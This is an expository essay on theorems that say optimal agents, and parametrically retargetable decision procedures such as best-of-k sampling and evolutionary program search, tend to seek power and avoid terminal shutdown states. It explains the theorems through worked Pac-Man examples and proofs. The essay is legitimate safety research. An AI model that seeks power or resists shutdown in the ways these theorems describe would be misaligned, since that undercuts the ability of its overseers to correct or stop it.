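# Parametric retargetability: do power-seeking theorems carry over from optimal agents to selection procedures?

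## The 2021 theorem and the question about selection loops

A decision procedure is parametrically retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as its goal, can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. An outcome is any final result the procedure can bring about, such as the end state of a game or a finished plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduced the property to extend an earlier theorem about artificial agents and power.

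The earlier theorem came out of a dispute over what capable AI systems would want. Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, replied that they were attributing human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues put the dispute in mathematical terms in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that leave more options open.

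### A fork with a ghost and two fruits

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a finite set of actions. For every state and action, a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a larger expected sum of discounted rewards from any state.

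Engineers usually choose a reward function and then look for a policy that does well on it. Turner and colleagues instead fix the environment, vary the reward function, and look at which first moves are optimal.

Their illustration is the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and Tadepalli later stripped down to a single fork. On the left stands a ghost, and touching it ends the game. On the right Pac-Man can finish at a cherry or at an apple. The usual score plays no part, so a reward function may put any number on any of the three outcomes. Suppose it puts 10 on the ghost, 5 on the cherry and 0 on the apple. Then the optimal policy walks into the ghost. Nothing in the mathematics forbids such a goal, and in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) Turner gave a starker one, a reward of 1 for dying and 0 for everything else. But the same three numbers can sit on the three outcomes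 in six ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Four of the six variants send Pac-Man right, and the count is the same for any three distinct numbers. These six variants form the reward function's orbit, which is the set of all variants made by reassigning its values among the outcomes. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means a majority within every orbit, not most of the goals that people are likely to write down. Later objections focus on this difference.

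### What the theorem states

To compare the options on two sides of a fork, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which records how much discounted time the policy spends in each state. The options at a state are the visit distributions available from it. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. At the fork, the right side contains a copy of the left, because swapping the labels "ghost" and "cherry" turns the only option on the left into one of the two on the right. The other option on the right is the apple.

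Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the agent can enter each region only by taking its action. If the larger region's options contain a copy of the smaller region's, then at every discount rate, at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour the larger region as favour the smaller. If the larger region also has an extra option that is uniquely best under some reward function, the same claim with the regions swapped is false.

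The copy has to match step for step, and Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy. If the ghost is next to Pac-Man and the cherry is ten steps down a corridor, the swap no longer turns one path into the other. Their main theorem avoids this problem by taking γ to 1, where only the average reward over an unlimited future counts and the ten steps make no difference. The theorem then only needs to consider the states where a policy can stay forever and the cycles it can repeat forever. In the full game, turning left into the ghost leads to one "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of such states and cycles. So for most reward functions, staying alive for the moment is optimal by average reward.

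Even when one side has thousands of options and the other has one, the 2021 theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger side as the smaller. Its proof does not establish how many more. Turner and Tadepalli supplied a ratio a year later.

### Power, and why shutdown costs options

"Power" has many senses, and Turner and colleagues take one from philosophy: the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a state on average over many reward functions. For a state s, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution D over reward functions R,

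$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects when it starts from s, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that first reward. The factor in front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

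Suppose each state's reward in the fork is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. At the ghost, the game ends and the agent collects that state's reward R at every step from then on, for a total of R/(1−γ). Subtracting the first R leaves γR/(1−γ), and multiplying by the formula's leading factor, (1−γ)/γ, gives R, which averages 1/2. In a corridor one step from either fruit, the same calculation gives the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With k places to settle, all one step away, the average is k/(k+1). More options therefore mean more power, though each further option adds less than the one before.

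Which state has the most power depends on D. If D puts all its weight on rewarding the ghost, the ghost has the most power. The theorem about power therefore also counts over an orbit, this time the orbit of D. At least as many distributions in that orbit give more power to the state with more options as give it less.

Leading to more power and being optimal are separate properties of an action. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet under uniform random rewards the first action is optimal only one time in three, because the higher-power state is a detour. On AXRP, Turner gives the example of a traveller who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot and could spend a step on an upgrade that adds that spot. The upgrade increases the traveller's power, but for most destinations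 it wastes a step. The two properties agree when the actions lead to disjoint sets of outcomes.

Models of a task often represent shutdown as a terminal state, one from which every action leads back to the same state, so an agent there has exactly one option. Turner and colleagues prove that under average reward, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for good. They may still pass through such a state, as when a robot stops in the middle of a room and then moves on. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so a policy that tends not to end there must also tend not to go there, provided other places to settle are within reach. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the conclusions that people draw from the theorem but accepts this step. The 2021 paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would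 accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorem assumed

The proofs require a finite environment, an agent that observes the full state at every step, and an exactly optimal policy. Deployed AI systems meet none of these conditions in any useful sense. A language model answering a question observes the conversation, not the state of the world, and training stops long before its policy is close to optimal. Turner and Tadepalli add that a reward function need not describe what a trained system pursues, because reward modifies a network during training without ensuring that the network will seek reward in new situations. Turner and colleagues acknowledged much of this, writing that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but that they expected the main conclusions to generalise.

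Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results about power to policies that are suboptimal by a small, bounded amount. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 from optimal policies to goals that an agent learns in training.

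Large departures from optimality are harder to deal with, as an example in an appendix to the 2021 paper shows. An agent chooses between two rooms. The left room leads to two end states, and half of the actions lead to each. The right room leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). By the definition above, the right room has more power. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random won't find those two actions in any reasonable time, so in practice it can reach two end states from the left room and only one from the right. Turner and colleagues respond with a second definition of power, relative to the policies that the agent is able to produce. A procedure can come across far fewer outcomes than exist, and this is normal for procedures that work by sampling.

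### Selection loops

Much of current AI works by sampling. A selection loop is a procedure that generates candidates, scores them and keeps some of them, once or repeatedly. It has three parts. The generator proposes candidates and can be treated here as a probability distribution over them. The evaluator gives each candidate a numerical score. The picking rule uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep, for example only the highest-scoring one.

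The simplest case is best-of-k, which Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) call a widely used method in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. They describe it as drawing a number of answers independently from a language model, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. A reward model is a function that scores answers by how well people would like them or by whether they are correct. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) also lists a majority vote among the answers and a separate verifier as ways to score them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more answers makes it more likely that a correct one is among them, but does not ensure that the selector will choose it.

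Jacobson and colleagues convert each score into a win rate, the probability that a fresh answer from the same model would score lower. For continuous scores, the win rate of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1, so the best of k answers has an expected win rate of k/(k+1). This equals the earlier figure for the power of a state with k places to settle, because both are the average of the largest of k uniform random numbers. But power is an average over reward functions with the options fixed, while the expected win rate is an average over sampled answers with the evaluator fixed.

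Evolutionary search over programs runs the loop many times. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent that pairs language models with automated evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 mathematical problems and explains the method with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many edges as possible without forming a triangle or a cycle of length four. A language model writes many variants of a simple program that builds such a graph. The evaluator, which is ordinary code that the user typically supplies, runs and scores each program, and the better programs become the starting material for the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only top-ranked, correct programs return to the database.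 Best-of-k draws every sample from the same generator, but here the generator changes because the model's next proposal depends on which earlier programs the loop kept and how they scored.

We first assume that no part of the loop looks ahead, although a language model may well plan while it writes a program. The generator produces candidates with fixed probabilities, the evaluator scores them, and the picking rule compares the scores. The loop still produces something that scores well, as an optimal policy does. The evaluator corresponds to the reward function in the 2021 theorem, and the candidates correspond to the outcomes.

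In Pac-Man, a selection loop can behave like an optimal policy, depending on what it samples. Suppose the generator produces random sequences of joystick moves, and a program scores each sequence by where it ends and keeps the best. If the sample includes at least one ending of each kind, the loop ends where the optimal policy would under all six reward functions in the table, so it goes right under four of them. If every sequence in the sample runs into the ghost, the loop ends at the ghost under all six.

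Most real loops lie between these extremes. If no part of a loop plans, but the loop as a whole picks what scores well, do most evaluators still steer it towards the larger set of outcomes? Results about optimal policies can't settle this, since the loop has no optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli's condition might, because it concerns only how a procedure's choice changes with its parameter.

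## The retargetability condition and its counting proof

Turner uses "retargetable" in a sense close to Alex Flint's in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot is retargetable because changing a few of its memory registers sends the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, since no microscopic change will make it settle in another place. A tree lies in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

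Turner and Tadepalli keep the idea of redirecting a procedure by changing one of its inputs, but their definition sets no limit on the size of the change. The definition uses two sets of outcomes, A and B, a set Θ of allowed parameters, and a function f(X | θ). Usually f(X | θ) is the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in X when its parameter is θ, but the proof works for any function that returns a number. A parameter θ favours B over A when f(B | θ) is larger than f(A | θ).

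At the Pac-Man fork, A contains only the ghost, B contains the cherry and the apple, and θ lists the utilities of the three outcomes in that order. If the agent always takes the outcome with the highest utility, f is 1 for the set containing it and 0 for the other. In a selection loop, θ is the evaluator, and f(X | θ) is the probability that the loop returns a candidate from X.

### Counting inside an orbit

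A permutation φ is a relabelling of the outcomes, and φ·θ is the parameter we get by moving the values in θ with their labels. The orbit of θ is the set of all its relabelled versions (definition 3.1). Ten outcomes with distinct values give an orbit of 3,628,800 parameters. Repeated values shrink the orbit, so the utilities 10, 10 and 0 have only three arrangements. The count covers only the arrangements that Θ allows.

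Orbits make it possible to say "most" without a probability distribution over parameters. There are infinitely many utility functions, and the share that favours B depends on how one weights them. An orbit is finite, and every parameter belongs to exactly one. Definition 3.2 therefore counts within each orbit separately. There is an orbit tendency of strength n towards B if, for every θ in Θ,

$$\left|\{\theta' \in \text{orbit}(\theta) : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n\,\left|\{\theta' \in \text{orbit}(\theta) : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

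The 2021 theorem used the case n = 1. Turner and colleagues compare it to an election in which each member of the orbit casts one vote for one side, although they acknowledge in a footnote to the 2021 paper that some members may be more likely choices than others.

### One relabelling gives a majority

In the simplest version of the condition, a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that φ·θ favours B for every θ that favours A (definition 3.3).

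At the fork, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry satisfies the condition. The swap turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5), and in both cases the agent chooses the cherry instead of the ghost. By Proposition 3.4, a simply retargetable procedure has an orbit tendency of strength 1. A permutation is invertible, so it never sends two different parameters to the same one. Each parameter that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so the parameters favouring A can't outnumber those favouring B.

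The same reasoning shows that the agent is not retargetable in the other direction. Four of the six arrangements favour a fruit and two favour the ghost, and no permutation can map four different arrangements to only two.

### Several relabellings and three clauses

One relabelling guarantees at least a tie in the vote, but the fork has a stronger majority than that. To get the ratio, Turner and Tadepalli use two swaps, one between the ghost and the cherry and one between the ghost and the apple. Applied to the two arrangements that favour the ghost, they give:

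| Favours the ghost | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0), cherry | (0, 5, 10), apple |
| (10, 0, 5) | (0, 10, 5), cherry | (5, 0, 10), apple |

The table lists each of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 once. Four favor the fruits and two do not, because each arrangement on the left is matched with two on the right, and no arrangement on the right is matched twice.

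Definition 3.5 states in general terms what makes this work. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that satisfy three clauses for every θᴬ in the orbit that favours A:

1. f(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < f(B | φᵢ·θᴬ) for every i. Each of the n relabellings turns a parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. φᵢ·θᴬ ∈ Θ for every i. Each relabelled parameter is one that the procedure can actually receive.
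3. φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j, for every θ′ in the orbit that favours A. Two different relabellings never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

The second clause matters when Θ is restricted. Suppose the designers of a game only use utilities that rank the ghost first, so that Θ contains (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) but none of the other four arrangements. The agent still takes whatever has the highest utility, and both swaps would still redirect it, but they lead to parameters outside Θ. Both parameters in Θ make the agent choose the ghost. The clause requires Θ to contain only the relabellings that the argument uses, not every relabelling of its members.

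The third clause prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the problem with a rule that takes the utilities 1, 2 and 3 in any order. The rule favours the ghost under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and a fruit under the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's turns each of the ghost's arrangements into one that favours a fruit, so the first clause holds for n = 2. But swapping ghost and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping ghost and apple in (2, 1, 3). The swaps produce only three different arrangements, so the rule favours a fruit as often as the ghost, not twice as often.

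### The proof

By Theorem 3.6, n-fold retargetability from A to B implies an orbit tendency of strength n towards B. The proof generalises the table above.

Take any orbit and suppose that a of its members favour A, b favour B and t favour neither. Apply φ₁ to each of the a members that favour A. A permutation can be undone, so the results are a different parameters. They belong to the same orbit because they are relabellings of its members, and by the second clause they are in Θ. By the first clause, they all favour B. The same holds for φ₂ and for each of the other permutations up to φₙ, which gives n groups of a parameters. By the third clause no parameter belongs to two groups. The orbit therefore has at least n × a different members that favour B, so

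$$b \ge n\,a.$$

The proof uses only the three clauses and the fact that permutations are reversible. It does not involve optimality, planning, rewards or probability. The hard part of applying the theorem is showing that a given procedure satisfies the three clauses.

Turner and colleagues left open in 2021 whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings gives a stronger tendency than an environment with one. The theorem shows that it does if the relabellings satisfy the third clause. A million relabellings that all swap the ghost with the cherry, and differ only in how they shuffle outcomes outside A and B, still guarantee only a one-to-one ratio. They fail the third clause because two of them can turn different arrangements that favour the ghost into the same arrangement, when the starting arrangements differ only in how the irrelevant values are shuffled.

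### From a ratio to a share

The ratio gives a lower bound on B's share of the vote. Since a is at most b/n, the total a + b is at most b(n+1)/n, and so

$$\frac{b}{a+b} \ge \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For the fork, n = 2, so the share is at least 2/3, which is exactly four out of six. With n = 100, it is at least 100/101.

This calculation leaves out the t members that favour neither side. Turner and Tadepalli's lemma B.3 counts these ties as agreement, so its bound is that at least n/(n+1) of the whole orbit favours B or is indifferent. The share that strictly favours B can be much smaller. With utilities 10, 10 and 0 and an agent that breaks ties at random, the three arrangements are (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). In the first two, the agent is equally likely to choose the ghost or a fruit, and only the third favours a fruit. So one third of the orbit strictly favours B, although B is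 at least as likely as A in all of it. A loop whose evaluator gives many candidates the same top score, as a pass/fail test does, will produce many ties.

The share is also a share of parameters, not the probability that the procedure ends in B. The theorem counts a preference of 51 to 49 the same as a certainty. For example, a rule might always take the ghost under the two arrangements that rank it first, and under the other four take a fruit with probability 0.51 and the ghost with probability 0.49. This rule is twofold retargetable, and two thirds of the orbit favours a fruit. But for an arrangement picked at random, the chance of ending at the ghost is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.49)/6 = 0.66.

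Turner and colleagues also point out that two majority results cannot always be combined into one. If two thirds of an orbit favours B over A and two thirds favours D over C, the two groups may share only one third of the orbit. A prediction about several choices in a row needs its own count, unless the individual majorities are so large that their overlap must also be a majority.

### Copies of a set

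The sizes of A and B do not appear in definition 3.5. Turner and Tadepalli therefore need a condition on the outcomes themselves to infer that the procedure is retargetable towards B from the fact that B is larger.

They state it for outcome lotteries, which list the probability of each outcome, because a choice often has several possible outcomes. At the fork, running into the ghost is the lottery (1, 0, 0), and the two fruits are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Applying a permutation to a lottery moves each outcome's probability to that outcome's new label.

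B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ turns A into a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves every other Bⱼ unchanged (definition A.7). Each permutation may only swap pairs of outcomes or leave outcomes in place. The two swaps from the table meet these conditions. Swapping ghost and cherry turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged, while swapping ghost and apple turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 0) unchanged. So the fruits contain two copies of the ghost.

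The third clause holds because each permutation must leave the other copies alone. Suppose an agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, and suppose that φ₁·θᴬ and φ₂·θ′ were the same parameter, where θᴬ and θ′ both favour A. Let v be the best expected utility in A under θᴬ, and v′ the best in A under θ′. Under the shared parameter, the best lottery in B₁ has expected utility v, because φ₁ moved A's values there, and the best in B₂ has v′, because φ₂ did the same. Since φ₁ does not disturb B₂, the best lottery in B₂ already had expected utility v′ under θᴬ, and θᴬ favours A, so v > v′. Since φ₂ does not disturb B₁, the best lottery in B₁ already had expected utility v under θ′, and θ′ favours A, so v′ > v. This is a contradiction, so the two parameters must be different. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general case the same way, with f in place of the best expected utility.

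Read literally, the definition also allows a set to contain any number of copies of itself, through the permutation that changes nothing. Turner and Tadepalli note this and accept it because requiring separate copies would rule out useful cases in which the copies share a lottery. This is harmless because if A and B are the same set, no parameter favours either one, and the theorem reduces to 0 ≥ n × 0.

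### Why size alone is not enough

It is tempting to shorten the condition to "B has more options than A". Turner has given a small counterexample, with

$$A = \{(1, 0, 0)\}, \qquad B = \{(0,\ 0.3,\ 0.7),\ (0,\ 0.7,\ 0.3)\}.$$

In the Pac-Man example, the left still leads to the ghost, but the right now has two doors. One gives a cherry with probability 0.3 and an apple with probability 0.7, and the other swaps these probabilities. B has twice as many lotteries as A but contains no copy of A, because relabelling the outcomes in (1, 0, 0) always gives a lottery that puts all its probability on one outcome, and neither door does that.

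To see the effect, let the agent maximise expected utility with the values 10, 8 and 0:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Value of the ghost | Value of the better door | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5.6 | A |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9.4 | B |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 9.4 | B |

The smaller set wins four to two because of the third and fourth rows. In those rows, a fruit has the highest utility, but the agent has at most a 70% chance of getting it, which is worth 7, while the ghost is worth 8 with certainty.

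With the values 10, 5 and 0, the same two rows switch to B because 7 is more than 5, and B wins four rows to two. In general, if the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, A wins the orbit whenever the middle value is above 7. Since some orbits favour A and others favour B, there is no orbit tendency in either direction.

Adding more doors whose chance of a cherry is between 30% and 70% doesn't help. Even with a million of them, one of the two original doors would still be the best on the right side, so the table would not change. One door that gave a cherry for certain would restore one copy of A, which would again guarantee that the right side at least ties.

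For a selection loop, it therefore matters what the evaluator scores. If it scores the candidates themselves, such as finished programs, each candidate counts as an outcome that the loop can bring about with certainty, and any large enough set contains copies of a smaller one. Suppose that 3 possible programs have some property and 300 do not. The 300 split into 100 groups of three, and swapping the 3 programs with any one group leaves the other groups unchanged, so the larger set contains 100 copies of the smaller. If the evaluator instead scores the uncertain results of running a program, each program corresponds to a lottery over results, and the 300 programs may contain no copy of the 3.

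Counting in whole copies also loses some precision. If A has three candidates and B has five, B contains only one full copy of A, so the theorem guarantees only a one-to-one ratio. For an evaluator with distinct scores and a loop that always returns the top candidate, the true ratio is five to three, because each of the eight candidates is equally likely to have the top score.

### Which labels the permutation moves

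The conclusion also depends on what the values are assigned to. Turner and Tadepalli show this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down leads to death.

Suppose the parameter gives a value to each action, and the procedure picks the action with the highest value. Four of the five actions are not down, so by the theorem at least four times as many parameters in each orbit favour those actions as favour down, and most parameters get the player killed. If the parameter instead gives a value to each final situation, then survival leads to many more situations than death, and most parameters favour going down. The results differ only because the first case permutes actions and the second permutes final situations.

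A claim that a procedure is retargetable must therefore specify the parameter and the two sets. In two otherwise identical loops, the majority of parameter settings can favor opposite sets if one evaluator scores the wording of a plan and the other scores its results. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over outcomes.

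### Procedures that ignore their parameter

Turner and Tadepalli test the definition on a few toy rules, and some of the results are surprising given the name.

One rule ignores the utilities and picks the ghost, the cherry or the apple with probability 1/3 each. It chooses a fruit with probability 2/3 whatever θ is, so no parameter favours A. The three clauses apply only to parameters that favour A, so the rule meets them automatically. Turner and Tadepalli call it trivially retargetable. It meets the condition for every n, so the share given by the formula, n/(n+1), can be as close to 1 as one likes. That is correct, since all six arrangements favour a fruit, but changing the utilities never changes the rule's choice probabilities.

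A second rule always picks the ghost, which is in A. Every parameter favours A, and no relabelling can change that, so the rule fails the first clause. A rule that always picks the cherry, which is in B, passes for the same reason as the random rule. Neither the ghost rule nor the cherry rule responds to its parameter, so whether each meets the condition depends only on which set contains the outcome it picks.

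A third rule responds to a parameter that has nothing to do with utilities. It takes a number from 1 to 6, picks the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise picks a fruit. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit, and each swap gives a different number, so the rule is fivefold retargetable towards the fruits. The ratio of five to one comes from how the rule assigns numbers to options, since there are only two fruits. If the rule instead picked a fruit on 1 and the ghost on the other five, it would be fivefold retargetable from the larger set to the smaller one.

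The condition therefore does not require the procedure to respond to its parameter at all. The random rule is not retargetable in Flint's sense, because no change to the utilities gives it a new target. It is retargetable under definition 3.5, because the definition concerns only the parameters for which a procedure favours A, and the random rule has none.

Best-of-k with k = 1 behaves the same way. It returns its single draw whatever the score, so its evaluator has no influence. The loop meets the condition for every n if the generator proposes a fruit with probability 0.6 and the ghost with probability 0.4, and fails it for every n if those probabilities are swapped.

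## Decision rules that meet the condition

Turner and Tadepalli use lemma B.9 to derive the three clauses of definition 3.5 from two properties that are usually easy to read off a rule's definition. This is faster than checking each clause separately for every procedure.

### Two properties and a fixed menu

Let C be the menu, the set of all outcome lotteries the procedure can choose from. A and B are subsets of C, and the parameter θ is now a utility function u over outcomes.

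One property is relabelling invariance, which means that the choice probabilities stay the same if we apply a relabelling φ to the outcomes and move their utilities along with them: f(X | u) = f(φ·X | φ·u). Suppose the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and an agent takes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. If the ghost and the cherry swap utilities, an invariant agent takes the cherry with probability 0.9 and the ghost with probability 0.08.

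The other property is monotonicity, which means the procedure is at least as likely to pick from a set as from any of its subsets. Any true choice probability has this property, since picking "a cherry or an apple" cannot be less likely than picking "a cherry".

Now suppose that B contains n copies of A, where the swap φᵢ turns A into the copy Bᵢ, and that u favours A. Then for every i,

$$f(B\mid\varphi_i\cdot u)\;\ge\; f(B_i\mid\varphi_i\cdot u)\;=\;f(A\mid u)\;>\;f(B\mid u)\;\ge\; f(B_i\mid u)\;=\;f(A\mid\varphi_i\cdot u).$$

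Monotonicity gives both "≥" signs and invariance gives both "=" signs (the second "=" also uses the fact that repeating a swap undoes it). The ">" is the assumption that u favours A. For the agent above, the chain is 0.92 ≥ 0.9 = 0.9 > 0.1 ≥ 0.08 = 0.08. The first term of the chain is greater than the last, so φᵢ·u favours B, which proves the first clause. The second clause holds because Θ contains every assignment of real numbers to outcomes. The third follows from the previous section's argument for expected-utility maximisers, with f in place of the best expected utility.

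Lemma B.10 also requires each swap to leave the menu unchanged. This holds at the fork, where the menu is just the ghost, the cherry and the apple. It can fail when the options are lotteries. Suppose Pac-Man faces three doors. The left door gives the ghost with probability 0.6 and an apple with 0.4. The right door gives a cherry with probability 0.6 and an apple with 0.4. The middle door gives a cherry for certain. Let A contain only the left door and B only the right one. Swapping ghost and cherry turns the left door into the right door, so B contains a copy of A. But it also turns the middle door into a certain ghost, which is not on the menu. With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, an agent that maximises expected utility takes the left door under three of the six arrangements, the middle door under two and the right door under only one. Without the middle door, the agent would take the right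 door in those two cases, whereas removing either of the other doors would not lead it to take the left door more often.

### Six rules at the fork

Proposition A.11 applies the lemma to a list of rules, beginning with maximising expected utility. Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, so a Pac-Man who always seeks the worst outcome also goes right under four of the six arrangements.

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks every option with some probability, but better options are exponentially more likely:

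$$\Pr(x) = \frac{e^{u(x)/T}}{\sum_{c\in C} e^{u(c)/T}}.$$

Here u(x) is the expected utility of option x, and the temperature T controls how strongly the agent prefers better options. When T is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best option, and when T is very high, it picks almost at random.

In Turner and Tadepalli's version of best-of-k, the k draws are uniform over the menu, with repeats allowed. With three options and k = 2, there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. The rule picks the best option in five of them, the second-best in three, and the worst in one, where both draws land on it.

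A satisficer picks at random among all options whose expected utility is at least some threshold t. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) describes the method. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) places it between two extremes. With q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it takes the best action that the base distribution ever produces. An option that straddles the cut-off gets only the leftover probability. At the fork with a uniform base distribution and q = 1/2, the best option has probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the second-best has the remaining 1/3.

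The table gives the probability of ending at a fruit when the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each value of the ghost's utility covers two arrangements, because the other two utilities can be assigned to the fruits in either order. Turner and Tadepalli list the probabilities for maximising, minimising, Boltzmann choice and satisficing, and the other two rows follow from the definitions.

| Rule | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 | Arrangements favouring fruit / ghost / neither |
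|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Minimise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Satisfice, t = 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Quantilize, q = 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

When the ghost is worth 10 or 5, only the ghost and one fruit pass the satisficer's threshold, and the agent is equally likely to take either. Four of the six arrangements are therefore ties. The satisficer favours the fruits in the other two and never favours the ghost, whereas the other rules favour the fruits in four arrangements and the ghost in two. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour the fruits under all four of their rules, which is wrong for the satisficer. The proposition still holds, because 2 is at least twice 0.

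The vote also depends on a rule's settings. If the satisficer's threshold is between 5 and 10, only the best option passes and the vote is 4–2 for the fruits. If the threshold is 0, everything passes and all six arrangements favour the fruits. The Boltzmann agent's vote changes from 4–2 to 6–0 above a temperature of about 10.4, because even a ghost worth 10 is then less likely to be chosen than the two fruits combined.

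In every row of the table, the probability of a fruit averages 2/3 over the six arrangements. This follows from invariance, because relabelling only reorders the members of an orbit, so each of the three outcomes gets the same total probability over the whole orbit. Similarly, if B contains n copies of A that do not overlap, each copy gets the same average probability as A, so B gets at least n times as much. This result is stronger than a majority in the vote, since the previous section showed that the fruits can win the vote 4 to 2 while the agent still ends at the ghost 66% of the time. The rule in that example is not invariant, because the agent takes the ghost with certainty when the ghost ranks first, but takes a fruit with probability only 0.51 when that fruit ranks first.

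### Any rule based on expected utility

Proposition A.11 covers a few familiar rules, while Theorem A.13 covers every rule that Turner and Tadepalli call EU-determined. A rule is EU-determined if the probability of choosing from X depends only on the expected utilities of the options in X and in the menu, and on the number of options in each. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps between A and those copies leave the menu unchanged, then every EU-determined rule has an orbit tendency of strength n towards B.

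The proof rests on lemma B.11, which holds because reordering a sum does not change it. If an option's probabilities and the utilities move to new labels together, its expected utility adds up the same products in a different order. For example, a door that gives a cherry with probability 0.3 and an apple with probability 0.7 has expected utility 3 when the cherry has utility 10 and the apple 0. If the labels "ghost" and "cherry" are swapped throughout, the door gives a ghost with utility 10 with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is still 3. A rule that depends only on these totals keeps the same choice probabilities under relabeling, which makes it invariant. Monotonicity needs no separate argument, because the theorem assumes that the rule returns a probability.

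A decision rule can meet the condition without being sensible. Turner's examples include agents that choose only plans whose expected utility is exactly 1 and agents that choose the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly generated number. Both kinds of agent tend to seek power.

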